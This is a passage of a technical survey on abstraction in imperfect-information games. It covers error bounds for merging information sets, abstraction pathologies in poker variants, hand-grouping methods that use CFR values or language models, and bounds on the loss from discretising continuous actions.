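In the first game, chance picks one of two equally likely states. Player one goes left or right, and player two then chooses between two outcomes. The original game shows both players the state, but the abstract game hides it from player one. In each pair of payoffs, player one's comes first:

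| State | Player one's move | Player two's options | Player two's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | (v, ε) or (0, 0) | (v, ε) |
| 1 | Right | (v, 0) or (0, ε) | (0, ε) |
| 2 | Left | (v, 0) or (0, ε) | (0, ε) |
| 2 | Right | (v, ε) or (0, 0) | (v, ε) |

In either state, whether player one goes left or right, player two then chooses whether player one gets v or 0. Only player two's payoffs differ between the states, and by no more than ε. Player two chooses based on these differences, so player one earns v by going left in state 1 and right in state 2. If player one cannot see the state, they earn v/2 whatever they do. The loss is v/2 however small ε is. Even when ε = 0, player two may choose in this way, since both options are then equally good for them.

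Refining the equilibrium does not help, because player two's choices are strictly optimal whenever ε is positive. Hiding the state from player two as well reduces the largest gain from deviating from v/2 to ε/2. Player two must then respond to "left" in the same way in both states, so player one would gain nothing by knowing the state, while player two could gain ε/2 by learning it. As in the attacker-defender game, the coarser abstraction gives better strategies.

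This example works because an arbitrarily small change in player two's payoffs can change player one's payoff by v. That cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where any change in one player's payoff is an equal and opposite change in the other's. The second game shows that the problem remains even when the game is zero-sum.

Chance picks one of four equally likely cases. Player one sees the case and either stops the game or continues. If player one continues, player two picks left or right. In the original game, player two sees a colour that separates cases A and B from C and D, but the abstract game hides this colour. The table shows player two's payoffs, which player one wants to be low.

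| Case | Colour | Player one stops | Continue, then left | Continue, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | −ε | −1 | 1 |
| B | Red | ε | 1 | −1 |
| C | Black | ε | −1 | 1 |
| D | Black | −ε | 1 | −1 |

After player one continues, case A has the same payoffs as C, and B has the same payoffs as D. Merging player two's red and black information sets therefore causes no payoff error or chance error.

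In an equilibrium of the abstract game, player two picks left and right equally often, which makes continuing worth 0 in every case. Player one therefore stops in A and D, where stopping gives player two a payoff of −ε, and continues in B and C. Player two is then equally likely to be in B, where left is correct, or in C, where right is correct, so mixing is optimal. Player two's average payoff is −ε/2.

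In the original game, if player one continues, player two can tell the case from the colour, since red must mean B and black must mean C. By choosing left after red and right after black, player two wins 1 each time and averages (1 − ε)/2. The gain from deviating is exactly ½.

Theorem 1 still applies to this game and shows where the loss occurs. If τ always picks left, it differs from the best reply only at black, where right is worth 1 and left −1. At the merged set, both are worth 0. Player two reaches black with probability 1/4, so the formula gives a loss of ¼ × 2 = ½. The loss comes entirely from probabilities, because the two kinds of case are equally likely at the merged set, but one of them is certain at red or black alone. Player one creates this difference by stopping in two cases and continuing in the others.

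The loss of ½ is what player two could gain against this particular opponent, and most of the weakness is in player one's strategy. With correct play, the original game is worth 0 to both players. Player two's even mixture guarantees −ε/2, only ε/2 less than correct play. Player one's strategy concedes up to (1 − ε)/2, because it was a best reply to someone who could not see the colour. Player one could have guaranteed 0 by always stopping.

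This fits a theorem in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) about two-player zero-sum games in which the abstraction coarsens only one player's information. It implies that refining the abstraction cannot make that player's strategy more exploitable, because the abstract equilibrium gives them the best guarantee among all strategies the abstraction allows, and a refinement only adds strategies. The theorem does not rule out an increase in exploitability for the player with full information.

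If the abstract game also prevented player one from telling A from C and B from D, player one would have to continue as often in A as in C, and as often in B as in D. Red and black would then carry no information about the best move. In every equilibrium of that game player two mixes evenly, and the most either player can gain by deviating in the original game is ε/2.

The game in which Lanctot and colleagues found that CFR gets stuck works in a similar way. Player two sees everything and ends the game in two of four cases, which leaves a forgetful player one with two equally likely nodes that require opposite actions. From the third round on, CFR always has player one pass to avoid this decision. Passing forgoes (1 − ξ)/4 per game, where ξ, between 0 and 1, is what player two collects by ending the game. Player one could do better without remembering anything more, so CFR has failed to solve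 even the abstract game. Kroer and Sandholm's examples show that losses can remain even when the abstract game is solved exactly.

Such a mismatch is easy to create by accident. If only player one confuses the jack and the queen in Kuhn poker, the deal that gives player one the jack and player two the queen has to match the deal with those cards swapped. But player two can still tell the cards apart, and may bet with one and check with the other. A poker abstraction that groups hands with similar prospects compares payoffs and chance, which were identical in the zero-sum example. Still, Kroer and Sandholm consider the matching condition too restrictive in practice, and CFR did well in Bluff without it.

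## Finding a good abstraction, and measuring what it loses

The 2014 bound depends only on the original and abstract games, so a designer could in principle search for the abstraction of a given size with the smallest bound. Earlier algorithms typically worked through the game tree one level at a time, deciding at each level which branches to merge. Kroer and Sandholm showed in the 2014 paper that this approach can miss even obvious lossless abstractions, and that two of the problems such an algorithm has to solve are computationally hard.

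### Merges that depend on each other

A game with just two kings and two jacks shows how a level-by-level algorithm fails. Each rank comes in hearts and spades, each player receives one card, and equal ranks split the pot. Suits don't affect play, so ignoring them is lossless.

An algorithm that starts with player one's card compares the branch for the king of hearts with the branch for the king of spades. Player two may hold the king of spades in the first branch and the king of hearts in the second. These branches match only if player two's kings count as the same card, but player two still has a separate information set for each king.

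Starting with player two's card doesn't help. If player two holds the king of hearts, player one has the king of spades with probability 1/3 and cannot have the king of hearts. Merging only player two's kings would make each of player one's kings appear with probability 1/6, which is a chance error of 1/3. The error disappears if player one's kings are merged too. Each merge is lossless only if the other is made too, so an algorithm that looks for lossless merges one level at a time finds neither.

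An algorithm must also check whether two subtrees match move for move. This is quick when nothing is hidden. The algorithm works up from the leaves and gives two nodes the same label whenever their children have the same labels. Information sets make the check harder because they connect nodes in different branches, and the matching must preserve those connections. Kroer and Sandholm proved that it is then as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points.

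A game can encode a network. Chance picks one of the network's links and then one of the two points it joins, and a player who sees only the chosen point makes a move. Each point becomes an information set, with one node for every link that meets there. If every point has at least one link, two games built this way match if and only if their networks match.

Choosing which actions to keep is NP-complete when the abstract game may keep only *k* of a player's actions and every removed action must map to one that remains. A special case is equivalent to a known NP-complete problem, deciding whether a group includes *k* people such that everyone else knows at least one of them. In the equivalent game, the player has one action per person, and an opponent who does not see the player's action picks a pair of strangers. The payoff is 0 if the action belongs to one of the pair, 2 if it belongs to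 the other, and 1 otherwise. Mapping an action to a stranger's action causes a payoff error of 2, while mapping it to an acquaintance's causes an error of at most 1. The player's actions can therefore be reduced to *k* with a payoff error of at most 1 only if the group includes *k* people such that everyone else knows at least one of them, and whenever it does, such a reduction exists.

### Choosing all the merges at once

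Kroer and Sandholm avoided the level-by-level problem with an integer program, an optimization problem with whole-number variables and linear constraints. The program covers the whole signal tree at once, so solving it can find merges that work only in combination.

They tested it on a poker game with two jacks, a queen and two kings. Each player receives a private card, and one public card follows a round of betting. Player one can receive any of the five cards, player two any of the remaining four, and the public card can be any of the last three, so the signal tree has 1 + 5 + 20 + 60 = 86 nodes. The game tree, which includes the betting, has 4,806 nodes. The integer program had 4,427 binary variables.

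The smallest lossless abstraction had 30 signal-tree nodes, the number left after ignoring suits. When Kroer and Sandholm allowed a loss of 5 chips, the program found one with 14.

The computation this approach needs grows quickly, because the number of pairs of nodes that might merge grows with the square of the number of nodes at a level. The lowest level of the test game has 60 nodes and 1,770 pairs. In the last round of Texas hold'em, even ignoring suits, a single player can have about 2.4 billion combinations of private and public cards, which makes about 3 × 10¹⁸ pairs. Kim and Sandholm remark that the few general-purpose abstraction techniques "are not very scalable". They list the techniques of Sandholm and Singh and of Kroer and Sandholm, which come from the same work as the bounds.

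### What the bound predicts

The allowance of 5 chips is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be much smaller. In the low-card version of Kuhn poker, for example, the 2014 bound is eight times the most that either player can gain against the simple equilibrium. The bound can still help a designer choose between abstractions.

For example, suppose the cards in Kim and Sandholm's 256-card Kuhn poker are divided into groups of *m* cards of neighbouring rank. Payoffs in the original and abstracted games differ only if both players' cards come from the same group, which has probability (*m* − 1)/255. The payoff error is then 2 chips. Because the groups are equal in size, there is no chance error, so the bound is 4(*m* − 1)/255.

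| Number of groups | Cards in each group | Bound, in chips per hand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 128 | 2 | 0.02 |

The bound for four groups is nearly worthless, since always folding costs at most one chip. For 128 groups it is strong.

If the 128 pairs are random, one pair ranks entirely above another only a third of the time. Otherwise, the winner depends on which cards the players hold. With average payoffs in the abstract game, the bound is about 2.3 chips, over a hundred times the figure for neighbouring cards. This fits Kim and Sandholm's measurements, in which adding more random groups did not reduce exploitability.

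### When a finer abstraction gives a worse strategy

A finer abstraction can give a worse strategy, as in the attacker-defender game. In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (2009), Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues found such "abstraction pathologies" in Leduc hold'em, a two-round poker game with six cards. They also proved that a finer abstraction cannot give a worse strategy in two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall if the abstraction limits only one player.

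The reason is that refinement only adds strategies. If the finer abstraction allows player one the strategies in a set A, and the coarser one those in a set B, then A contains all of B, and the best guaranteed payoff cannot fall:

max over σ₁ in A of [ min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ] ≥ max over σ₁ in B of [ min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ],

where σ₂ ranges over all of player two's strategies in the original game.

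*Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* adapts this theorem to games like Texas hold'em, but states it with a strict inequality, which would mean the finer abstraction's strategy is always less exploitable than the coarser one's. The strict version is false, and the proof in the paper's appendix establishes only the weak inequality. For example, in Kuhn poker with two suits, a player who ignores suits and a player who sees them can both play perfectly.

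The argument fails if the abstraction also limits player two. The equilibrium strategy then has the best guarantee against opponents in the abstract game, but the real opponent has more strategies to choose from. Extra information may help player one exploit the opponent's lack of information that it would have in the original game.

Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate the loss from abstraction exactly. In the table, each player in the abstract game can either tell all the cards apart or tell only whether a card is low or a king. The last column gives the most that player one's equilibrium strategy from the abstract game can lose per hand in the original game.

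| Player one sees | Player two sees | Player one's largest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every card | Every card | 1/18 |
| Low or king | Every card | 1/9 |
| Low or king | Low or king | 1/6 to 1/3, depending on the equilibrium |
| Every card | Low or king | 1/6 to 1/3, depending on the equilibrium |

Giving player one better information halves the loss if player two can distinguish every card, but leaves the range unchanged if player two cannot tell a jack from a queen. Player one does better with a model that gives player one coarse information and player two full information than with one that gives player one full information and player two only partial information.

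The last two rows show a range because always checking and always betting are both optimal against the half-blind opponent. When that opponent holds a low card and faces an automatic bet, they lose one chip on average whether they call or fold. A real opponent folds the jack and calls with the queen, so player one loses 1/3 of a chip per hand by always betting. If a solver returned "always check" for the coarser game and "always bet" for the finer one, refining the abstraction would double the loss.

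Some pathologies don't depend on which equilibrium the solver returns. In the four-case zero-sum game from Kroer and Sandholm's 2018 paper, player one's equilibrium strategies lose nothing in the original game if the abstraction hides the colour from player two and the matching distinctions from player one. Restoring only player one's information raises the possible loss to (1 − ε)/2.

### How much forgetting costs in poker

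Training a player against an unabstracted opponent also gives a way to measure the abstraction. The resulting strategy is the least exploitable one that the abstraction allows, so its exploitability does not depend on which abstract equilibrium a solver finds. Johanson and colleagues developed such a method in 2012. *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) used this exploitability to compare abstractions of Texas hold'em, and it predicted the results of matches between programs better than earlier measures had. Strategies computed in abstractions with imperfect recall were less exploitable than those computed with perfect recall, and won more in direct play.

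Forgetting how a hand developed also loses information, and *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* measures this loss by counting how many hands an algorithm can ever tell apart. Standard algorithms ignore this history and group hands by their chances of winning, now and in later rounds. In the last round of Texas hold'em, they therefore can't distinguish two hands that win, tie and lose against the same numbers of opposing hands. The table shows how many classes of hands remain distinct in limit Texas hold'em.

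| Round | Ignoring suits only | Current and future outcomes | Outcomes in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before public cards | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Three public cards | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| Four public cards | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| Five public cards | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

A standard algorithm can use at most 20,687 groups in the last round, however much memory it has. The paper calls this kind of limit a resolution bound. Unlike a solution-quality bound, it does not limit ε.

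In Leduc hold'em, these algorithms merge a pair of jacks with a pair of kings after the public card, because both beat every hand the opponent could hold. But a player with the pair of jacks started with the weakest card and may have bet differently in the first round than one who started with a king. Considering only present and future outcomes reduces the nine combinations of private and public rank to three classes. Also separating hands by their first-round class gives seven.

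The paper tests the effect on a three-round poker game with 40 cards. The last round has 62,020 classes if players ignore only suits, which loses nothing, 51,228 if they use outcomes from every round, and 3,957 if they use only current outcomes. Strategies that used only current outcomes were much more exploitable than the others, while those that used outcomes from every round were close to the lossless ones. This held whether the abstraction limited one player or both.

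The history-keeping abstraction had about 13 times as many groups in the last round, so we cannot tell from this experiment which method makes better use of limited memory. In a separate test, two standard algorithms did worse than the full set of current-outcome classes, but they had only a tenth as many groups in the second and third rounds.

### Grouping hands after a short run of CFR

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to build abstractions with less game-specific knowledge. None has a bound on solution quality, so the evidence for each is how well its strategies performed.

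In *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, Li and Huang (2026) first run a few rounds of CFR on the original game. They record the expected value of each hand at every decision point, give the earliest decisions the most weight, and group hands with similar values. They then use CFR to solve the abstract game, in which all hands in a group are played the same way.

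This works because CFR ranks hands accurately long before it finds good strategies for playing them. In all three test games, the ranking of hands by value after ten rounds of CFR had a correlation above 0.996 with the ranking after 50,000 rounds, although the strategies after ten rounds were still far from equilibrium.

The first test game was the last betting round of no-limit Texas hold'em, with 1,081 possible hands. The second used two sets of public cards and split the pot between them. The third had 500 abstract hands and random payoffs. The comparison method groups hands by equity, the probability of winning at a showdown. The table lists exploitability in thousandths, averaged over ten versions of each game.

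| Game | Groups | Equity | Values after 10 rounds | Values after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold'em endgame | 20 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Hold'em endgame | 200 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Two sets of public cards | 20 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Two sets of public cards | 200 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Random payoffs | 20 | 31.0 | 22.8 | 24.2 |
| Random payoffs | 200 | 16.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The gains are largest where a single number describes a hand badly, as when there are two sets of public cards and a hand can be strong on one and weak on the other. In the ordinary endgame, equity already captures most of what matters, and with 200 groups, grouping hands by equity did slightly better than grouping them by values from ten rounds.

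Ten rounds on the full endgame add only 2.7 per cent to the computation needed to run 2,000 rounds on the abstract game with 200 groups. The 500 rounds that gave the best result in that row take about 1.35 times as much computation as the abstract solve. The two together use enough computation to run about 870 rounds of CFR on the original game without abstraction.

The method also needs the original game to fit in memory, so it cannot abstract all of no-limit Texas hold'em. Li and Huang suggest using it on the smaller subgames that a program solves during play. The method assumes that players receive all their private information at the start, which excludes games such as mahjong.

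### Grouping hands with language models

Kim and Sandholm used word embedding, a language-processing technique that represents words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. They treated each action or dealt card as a word and each record of play as a sentence. For 256-card Kuhn poker, they trained the embeddings on a billion hands of equilibrium play and then grouped cards with similar embeddings. The embeddings recovered much of the cards' ranking, although the training included no information about it. For example, the nearest neighbours of card 127 were all between 119 and 126.

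The resulting abstractions were less exploitable than random ones, and the advantage grew with the number of groups. Sorting the cards by rank and splitting the sorted list into equal groups worked even better. Generating the training data also required an equilibrium of the original game, which an abstraction is meant to help find. Kim and Sandholm suggest using records of human play instead.

In a second test, on a version of Leduc hold'em with 13 ranks, they avoided the need for such records by using general embedding models from OpenAI and Google to turn written descriptions of the cards into numbers. These abstractions also generally beat random ones, but the advantage did not grow with size, and sorting by hand strength almost always did better.

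*Abstraction Agent* describes a method that needs only the rules of the game in ordinary language. A language model proposes several features of a hand, such as how likely later cards are to improve it, and scores every hand on each one. A conventional program then discards features that hardly vary or duplicate others, and groups hands with similar scores.

The main test used two endgames from no-limit Texas hold'em with one public card still to come. The comparison method grouped hands by their average chance of winning. With 20 groups, the language model's abstractions were 30 and 25 per cent more exploitable than the comparison method's in the two endgames. With 50 groups they were 26 and 18 per cent less exploitable, and with 100 groups they were 64 and 60 per cent less exploitable. These figures are averages over ten runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With both 50 and 100 groups, two smaller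 open-weight models given the same instructions did worse than the comparison method.

A method that also measures how much the next card may change a hand's strength did better than the language model. With 50 groups, its exploitability was 0.5 per cent of the pot in one endgame and 2.5 per cent in the other, compared with 1.4 and 4.8 per cent for the language model. The method needs a program that can evaluate every hand, and many games have no such program.

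Language models' training data includes a lot of writing about poker, so the paper also tests the method on an invented betting game about racing rovers. Each player's rover has a hidden power, grip and favourite terrain, and the players learn the terrain between two rounds of betting. Some rovers are excellent on one terrain and ordinary elsewhere, while others travel the same average distance more reliably. Grouping rovers by average distance merges these two kinds. The language model's abstractions were 8 per cent less exploitable than this grouping with five groups and 34 per cent less with 30. They were about as exploitable as those from a method that used both the average distance and its variability.

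### Learning the abstract game from play

All these methods start from a written version of the game or its rules. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, instead train neural networks on complete records of simulated games to predict what follows from each pair of actions. For each public state (everything that both players can see), the networks also sort each player's information sets into at most *L* groups. During play, the program uses the networks' predictions to build a small abstract game a few moves deep and solves it with CFR+.

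Kubíček and Lisý measured exploitability in two small games without chance moves. With enough groups, the look-ahead strategies were less exploitable than those of a policy network trained at the same time by the Regularized Nash Dynamics algorithm. In a five-card bidding game with hidden bids, the largest public state contains 30 information sets. With *L* = 30, each set has its own group, so the abstraction merges nothing. Some exploitability remained even then, mainly because the networks predicted payoffs imperfectly. This remaining loss resembles a payoff error in the 2014 theorem, but nobody has calculated a bound from it.

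Kubíček and Lisý could not compute exact exploitability for versions of the same game with 10, 13 and 15 cards, so they played their program against separately trained policy networks. It won between 54 and 80 per cent of the time. A program can beat one opponent often and still lose heavily to another, so these win rates do not measure how exploitable it is.

Using fewer groups also makes players in the abstract game forget information. Kubíček and Lisý note that CFR is known to converge in some of the resulting games, including the bidding game, where the forgetting can be traced to players losing track of their own past actions. They could not guarantee that it converges in Stratego, Battleships or a form of chess in which players cannot see all of their opponent's pieces.

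## Bounding the loss from discretising continuous actions

When a seller can name any price in a range, the common approach is to discretise the range and solve the resulting finite game (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*). Hellwig and Leininger write in *A Note on the Relation between Discrete and Continuous Games* that often no single discretisation is the natural one, even when the real choices are discrete. A bound on the loss from discretising helps a designer judge a proposed set of points, called a grid.

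### When everyone moves once

Suppose each player chooses a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other choices, and the game then ends. Player i's payoff is Lipschitz continuous in their own action, with constant L, if

|u_i(a, b) − u_i(a′, b)| ≤ L · |a − a′|

for all actions a and a′ of player i and all actions b of the other players. With L = 4, moving an action by 0.05 changes the payoff by at most 0.2. Linear payoffs satisfy this condition, and so do quadratic payoffs on a bounded set, as *Computing Nash equilibria for integer programming games* (2020) points out. A payoff that jumps, like that of a bidder who wins by bidding slightly more than a rival, does not satisfy it for any L.

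Now restrict every player to a grid, chosen so that no action is further than δ from the nearest grid point, and find a Nash equilibrium of this finite game. *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (2007) gives a short proof that the result is an Lδ-Nash equilibrium of the continuous game:

1. Take any action a that a player might deviate to, and let a′ be the nearest grid point. By the Lipschitz condition, a earns at most Lδ more than a′.
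2. The player could have chosen a′ in the grid game, so a′ earns no more than the equilibrium strategy.
3. The deviation to a therefore gains at most Lδ.

The bound still holds if the other players randomise, because an inequality that holds for each of their actions also holds on average. If we divide the interval into k equal cells and put a grid point in the middle of each, δ is 1/(2k) and the bound is L/(2k).

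Some games reach this bound. Suppose a hider and a seeker each choose a point between 0 and 1, and the seeker pays the hider the distance between them, so L = 1. With ten cells, the grid runs from 0.05 to 0.95. In every equilibrium of the grid game, the seeker's average position is 0.5 and the hider earns 0.45. In the continuous game, the hider can earn 0.5 by moving to 0, a gain of Lδ = 0.05.

The argument also works under a weaker Hölder condition, where the payoff changes by at most a constant times some power of the distance, but the grid may have to be much finer. If moving by a distance d can change the payoff by √d, a bound of 0.05 requires 200 cells instead of ten.

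*The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Peng and Peng, 2026) proves a version for any continuous payoffs and any finite number of players. The proof uses a grid so fine that rounding a player's own action lowers that player's payoff by at most ε/4. It then rounds each payoff on the grid to a fraction within ε/8 and solves the resulting game to within ε/4. Each payoff comparison involves two rounded payoffs, so the total loss is at most ε/4 + 2 × ε/8 + ε/4, which is less than ε. A fine enough grid exists whenever the payoffs are continuous on closed, bounded intervals, but finding it requires knowing how fast the payoffs can change.

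### When another player sees the action

Suppose a seller names a price between 0 and 1, and a buyer who values the object at 0.5 sees the price and decides whether to buy. If the buyer accepts a price a, the seller gets a and the buyer gets 0.5 − a. Otherwise both get nothing. If the seller can only name prices on the grid 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, then in one equilibrium the buyer accepts every price up to 0.45 and refuses the rest, and the seller asks for 0.45.

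The grid game does not specify how the buyer responds to a price of 0.37 or 1. If the buyer accepted every price off the grid, the seller could ask for 1 and gain 0.55. The one-shot proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that the other players do the same thing whether the player chooses a or a′.

A natural rule is for the buyer to answer each price as if it were the nearest grid price. If we round 0.5 down to 0.45, the buyer then accepts any price up to 0.5. The seller's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0 just above that price, so it is not Lipschitz continuous in the price once we fix the buyer's strategy. But the payoffs after "buy" and after "refuse" are each Lipschitz continuous, and the buyer gives the same answer throughout a cell. So the seller can gain at most 0.05 by leaving the grid, which happens when it asks for 0.5 instead of 0.45.

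An action can also affect the probabilities of chance events. For example, a radio message is more likely to get through at higher power, so rounding the power level changes the probability that the message gets through as well as the payoff.

### One prototype subtree for every action

In 2015, Kroer and Sandholm proved what were, to their knowledge, the first bounds for such sequential games. The bounds apply only if every action a in a continuous interval leads to a copy of the same prototype subtree, with the same players moving in the same order and having the same number of choices. Only the payoffs and the chance probabilities may vary with a. A function μ_z(a) gives the payoff at each leaf z, and a function ρ_s(a) gives the probabilities at each chance node s. In the sale, the prototype is the buyer's decision followed by two leaves. If the players make several continuous choices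 in a row, the functions depend on all the continuous actions so far.

The copies must also match in what players know. Definition 1 in the paper requires every node in a copy to satisfy one of two conditions:

- **Hidden action.** The node's information set also contains the matching node in every other copy. The player to move does not know which action in the interval led there.
- **Visible action.** The information set contains no node from outside the copies. In addition, if two nodes in one copy share an information set, the matching nodes in any other copy must share one too. A player who sees the action then has a separate but identically arranged decision after each action.

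The hider and seeker fit the hidden case, and the seller and buyer fit the visible one.

The proof requires all the nodes in one original information set to round to nodes in a single information set of the discretised game. The visible-action condition does not quite guarantee this, because its wording also covers players who learn only partial information about the action. Suppose the buyer learns only whether the price is above 0.47. Then 0.49 and 0.56 are both high prices, but 0.49 rounds to 0.45, which is low. The buyer would have to treat some high prices as low without knowing the exact price. Moving the cut-off to 0.5, where two cells meet, solves the problem.

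*All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) describes a related difficulty in games where later players see continuous functions of earlier actions. There are two very different ways to approximate such games by finite ones, and they can lead to different strategic structures. The choice of grid could matter, for example, when a third player sees only the sum of two earlier actions. Ten equally spaced points for each action give 100 pairs but only 19 different sums. Moving the points slightly can make all 100 sums different, so that the third player learns both actions, which the sum does not generally reveal in the continuous game.

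### Rounding as an abstraction

A discretisation map g sends each action in an interval to a grid point. Kroer and Sandholm require g to round each continuous action independently of the others. To carry a strategy back to the continuous game, a player chooses only grid points, each with its probability in the discretised game. If someone takes an action off the grid, everyone then plays as they would after the grid point g sends it to.

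The discretised game is then an abstraction like those in the 2014 theorem. The map g assigns each action a representative, the matching between copies extends this to nodes, and the conditions on information extend it to information sets. The lifted strategy uses only grid points, so it also avoids the problem in the Kuhn game with two bet sizes, where the bet size revealed the card.

The error terms need only small changes. At a leaf, the payoff error is |μ_z(a) − μ_z(g(a))|, where a stands for all the continuous actions on the path to z. It combines up the tree as before, except that the average at a chance node becomes an integral if chance has a continuous range of outcomes. The chance error ε⁰_k at height k is an expected value instead of a maximum. Theorem 2 states that any Nash equilibrium of the discretised game gives an ε-Nash equilibrium of the continuous game, with

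ε = max over players i of [ 2ε^R_i + Σ_{k∈H_i} ε⁰_k W ] + 2 Σ_{k∈H₀} ε⁰_k W.

As in the 2014 theorem, ε^R_i is the payoff error at the root, W is the largest payoff, and H_i and H₀ are the heights at which player i and chance move, respectively.

Corollary 3 replaces each ε⁰_k by a quantity ξ⁰_k, calculated directly from the functions that give chance's probabilities:

ε = max over players i of [ 2ε^R_i + Σ_{k∈H_i} ξ⁰_k W ] + 2 Σ_{k∈H₀} ξ⁰_k W.

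At a height where chance moves, ξ⁰_k is the difference between the probability of each grid outcome and the total probability of the outcomes that round to it, summed over the grid outcomes and averaged over the chance nodes at that height. At a height where a player moves, ξ⁰_k uses the same comparison for chance's probability of leading to each node in an information set.

The printed formula for ξ⁰ at information sets omits the division by the set's total probability that appears in the definition of ε⁰. Suppose chance leads to two nodes in an information set with probabilities 0.01 and 0.02 in the continuous game, and 0.02 and 0.01 in the discretised one. The player then believes the first node is twice as likely as the second, when the reverse is true, which is a chance error of 2/3. Without the division, ξ⁰ is 0.02. The formula needs the division for ξ⁰ to be an upper limit on ε⁰.

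### Ten grid points

Suppose a player chooses an action in [0, 1], every payoff is Lipschitz continuous in that action with constant 4, and chance's probabilities do not depend on it. Put ten points in the middle of ten equal cells. No action is more than 0.05 from its grid point, so the payoff error is at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The chance errors are zero, so

ε = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

Moving from one end of the interval to the other can change a payoff by up to 4, so the bound is a tenth of that. With k points, the bound is L/k, so reducing it to 0.1 takes 40 points.

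If the game has a second continuous move with the same Lipschitz constant and also ten points, rounding both actions can change a payoff by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the bound doubles to 0.8. The number of action combinations rises from 10 to 100, and the discretised tree repeats the rest of the game for each one. The table extends this to m moves, where the bound is mL/k and the number of combinations is k^m.

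| Continuous moves in a row | Bound with 10 points each | Combinations | Points each for a bound of 0.4 | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 400 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1,000 | 30 | 27,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 10,000 | 40 | 2,560,000 |

Errors add up only along a path. If a player chooses between two branches that each contain one continuous move, the payoff error is the larger of the two branch errors, and the total number of combinations is the sum of the numbers in each branch rather than their product.

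These bounds are larger than necessary when only the players' actions are continuous and chance's probabilities do not depend on those actions. The lifted strategies use only grid points, so together they earn what they earned in the discretised game. If one player deviates, the others still choose grid points and respond to each of that player's actions as if it had been rounded to the grid. Rounding all of the deviating player's actions gives a strategy for the discretised game, where it earns no more than the player's equilibrium strategy. The player therefore gains at most the change in payoff caused by this rounding, and that change enters the bound only once.

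This argument extends the one-shot proof to sequential games and halves the bound in the ten-point example to 0.2. For the seller and buyer, it gives a bound of 0.05, which is exactly what the seller can gain, while Theorem 2 gives 0.1. If two players make two continuous moves each, ten points per move are enough for a bound of 0.4, so the discretised game needs 10,000 combinations instead of 2,560,000. The argument also covers approximate solutions, since using an ε′-Nash equilibrium of the discretised game adds only ε′ to the bound.

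### When the continuous game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium

None of these bounds requires the continuous game to have an exact equilibrium. This is useful because continuous sequential games can lack a subgame-perfect equilibrium even when all payoffs are continuous. Harris (1990) gives an example involving a dog race in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves*.

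Two punters, A and B, choose amounts a and b, each between 0 and 1, to inject into both greyhounds, C and D. The greyhounds then choose their finishing times, and two referees each name a winner. Punter A gets 1 − a if both referees name C, and −1 − a otherwise. Punter B gets 1 − b if both name D, and −1 − b otherwise.

Suppose the punters inject amounts a and b. If a + b is positive, the greyhounds randomise so that they never tie. The referees agree on the winner, each greyhound wins half the time, and the punters earn −a and −b. If both punters inject nothing, both greyhounds finish at exactly 1/2 and the referees are indifferent. The referees decide separately, so they cannot use a shared coin toss to coordinate their choices, and at least one punter earns less than zero on average. That punter would do better by injecting a tiny amount, but no positive amount is best because a smaller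 one is always better.

In one approximate equilibrium, punter A injects 0.001, B injects nothing, and both referees name D if there is a tie. A could gain less than 0.001 by injecting a smaller positive amount and would lose by injecting nothing. Everyone else is already playing optimally.

In Harris's wider class of games, a sequence of subgame-perfect equilibria on ever finer grids can approach play that is possible only if the players see a public random signal. Robson, Harris and Reny (1995), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information*, proved that adding such a signal restores the existence of subgame-perfect equilibrium in a large class of dynamic games. Harris lists games with perfect information and zero-sum games among those that do not need the signal.

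Refinements that rely on mistakes are also harder to define with infinitely many actions. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) points out that no player can give positive probability to each of uncountably many actions. The 2014 proof avoids this problem because it applies its refinement to the discretised game, which is finite.

### When chance depends on the action

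Kroer and Sandholm suggest wifi jamming as an application. In existing models, the jammer and the transmitter chose from a few fixed power levels, although software-defined radios can vary their power almost continuously.

In a simple version, a transmitter chooses a power level a between 0 and 1, and a message worth 10 gets through with probability 0.2 + 0.6a. Rounding a to the nearest of the ten grid points 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 changes the probabilities of success and failure by up to 0.03 each, so the chance error is 0.06. There is no payoff error, so the bound on the loss is 2 × 0.06 × 10 = 1.2. The actual loss is 0.3, because full power earns an expected 8 and the best grid point, 0.95, earns 7.7.

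If nobody moves after chance, replacing the chance move with its average payoff, 2 + 6a, is better. The payoff error is then 0.3, and Theorem 2 bounds the loss by 0.6. The direct argument gives a bound of 0.3, which equals the loss.

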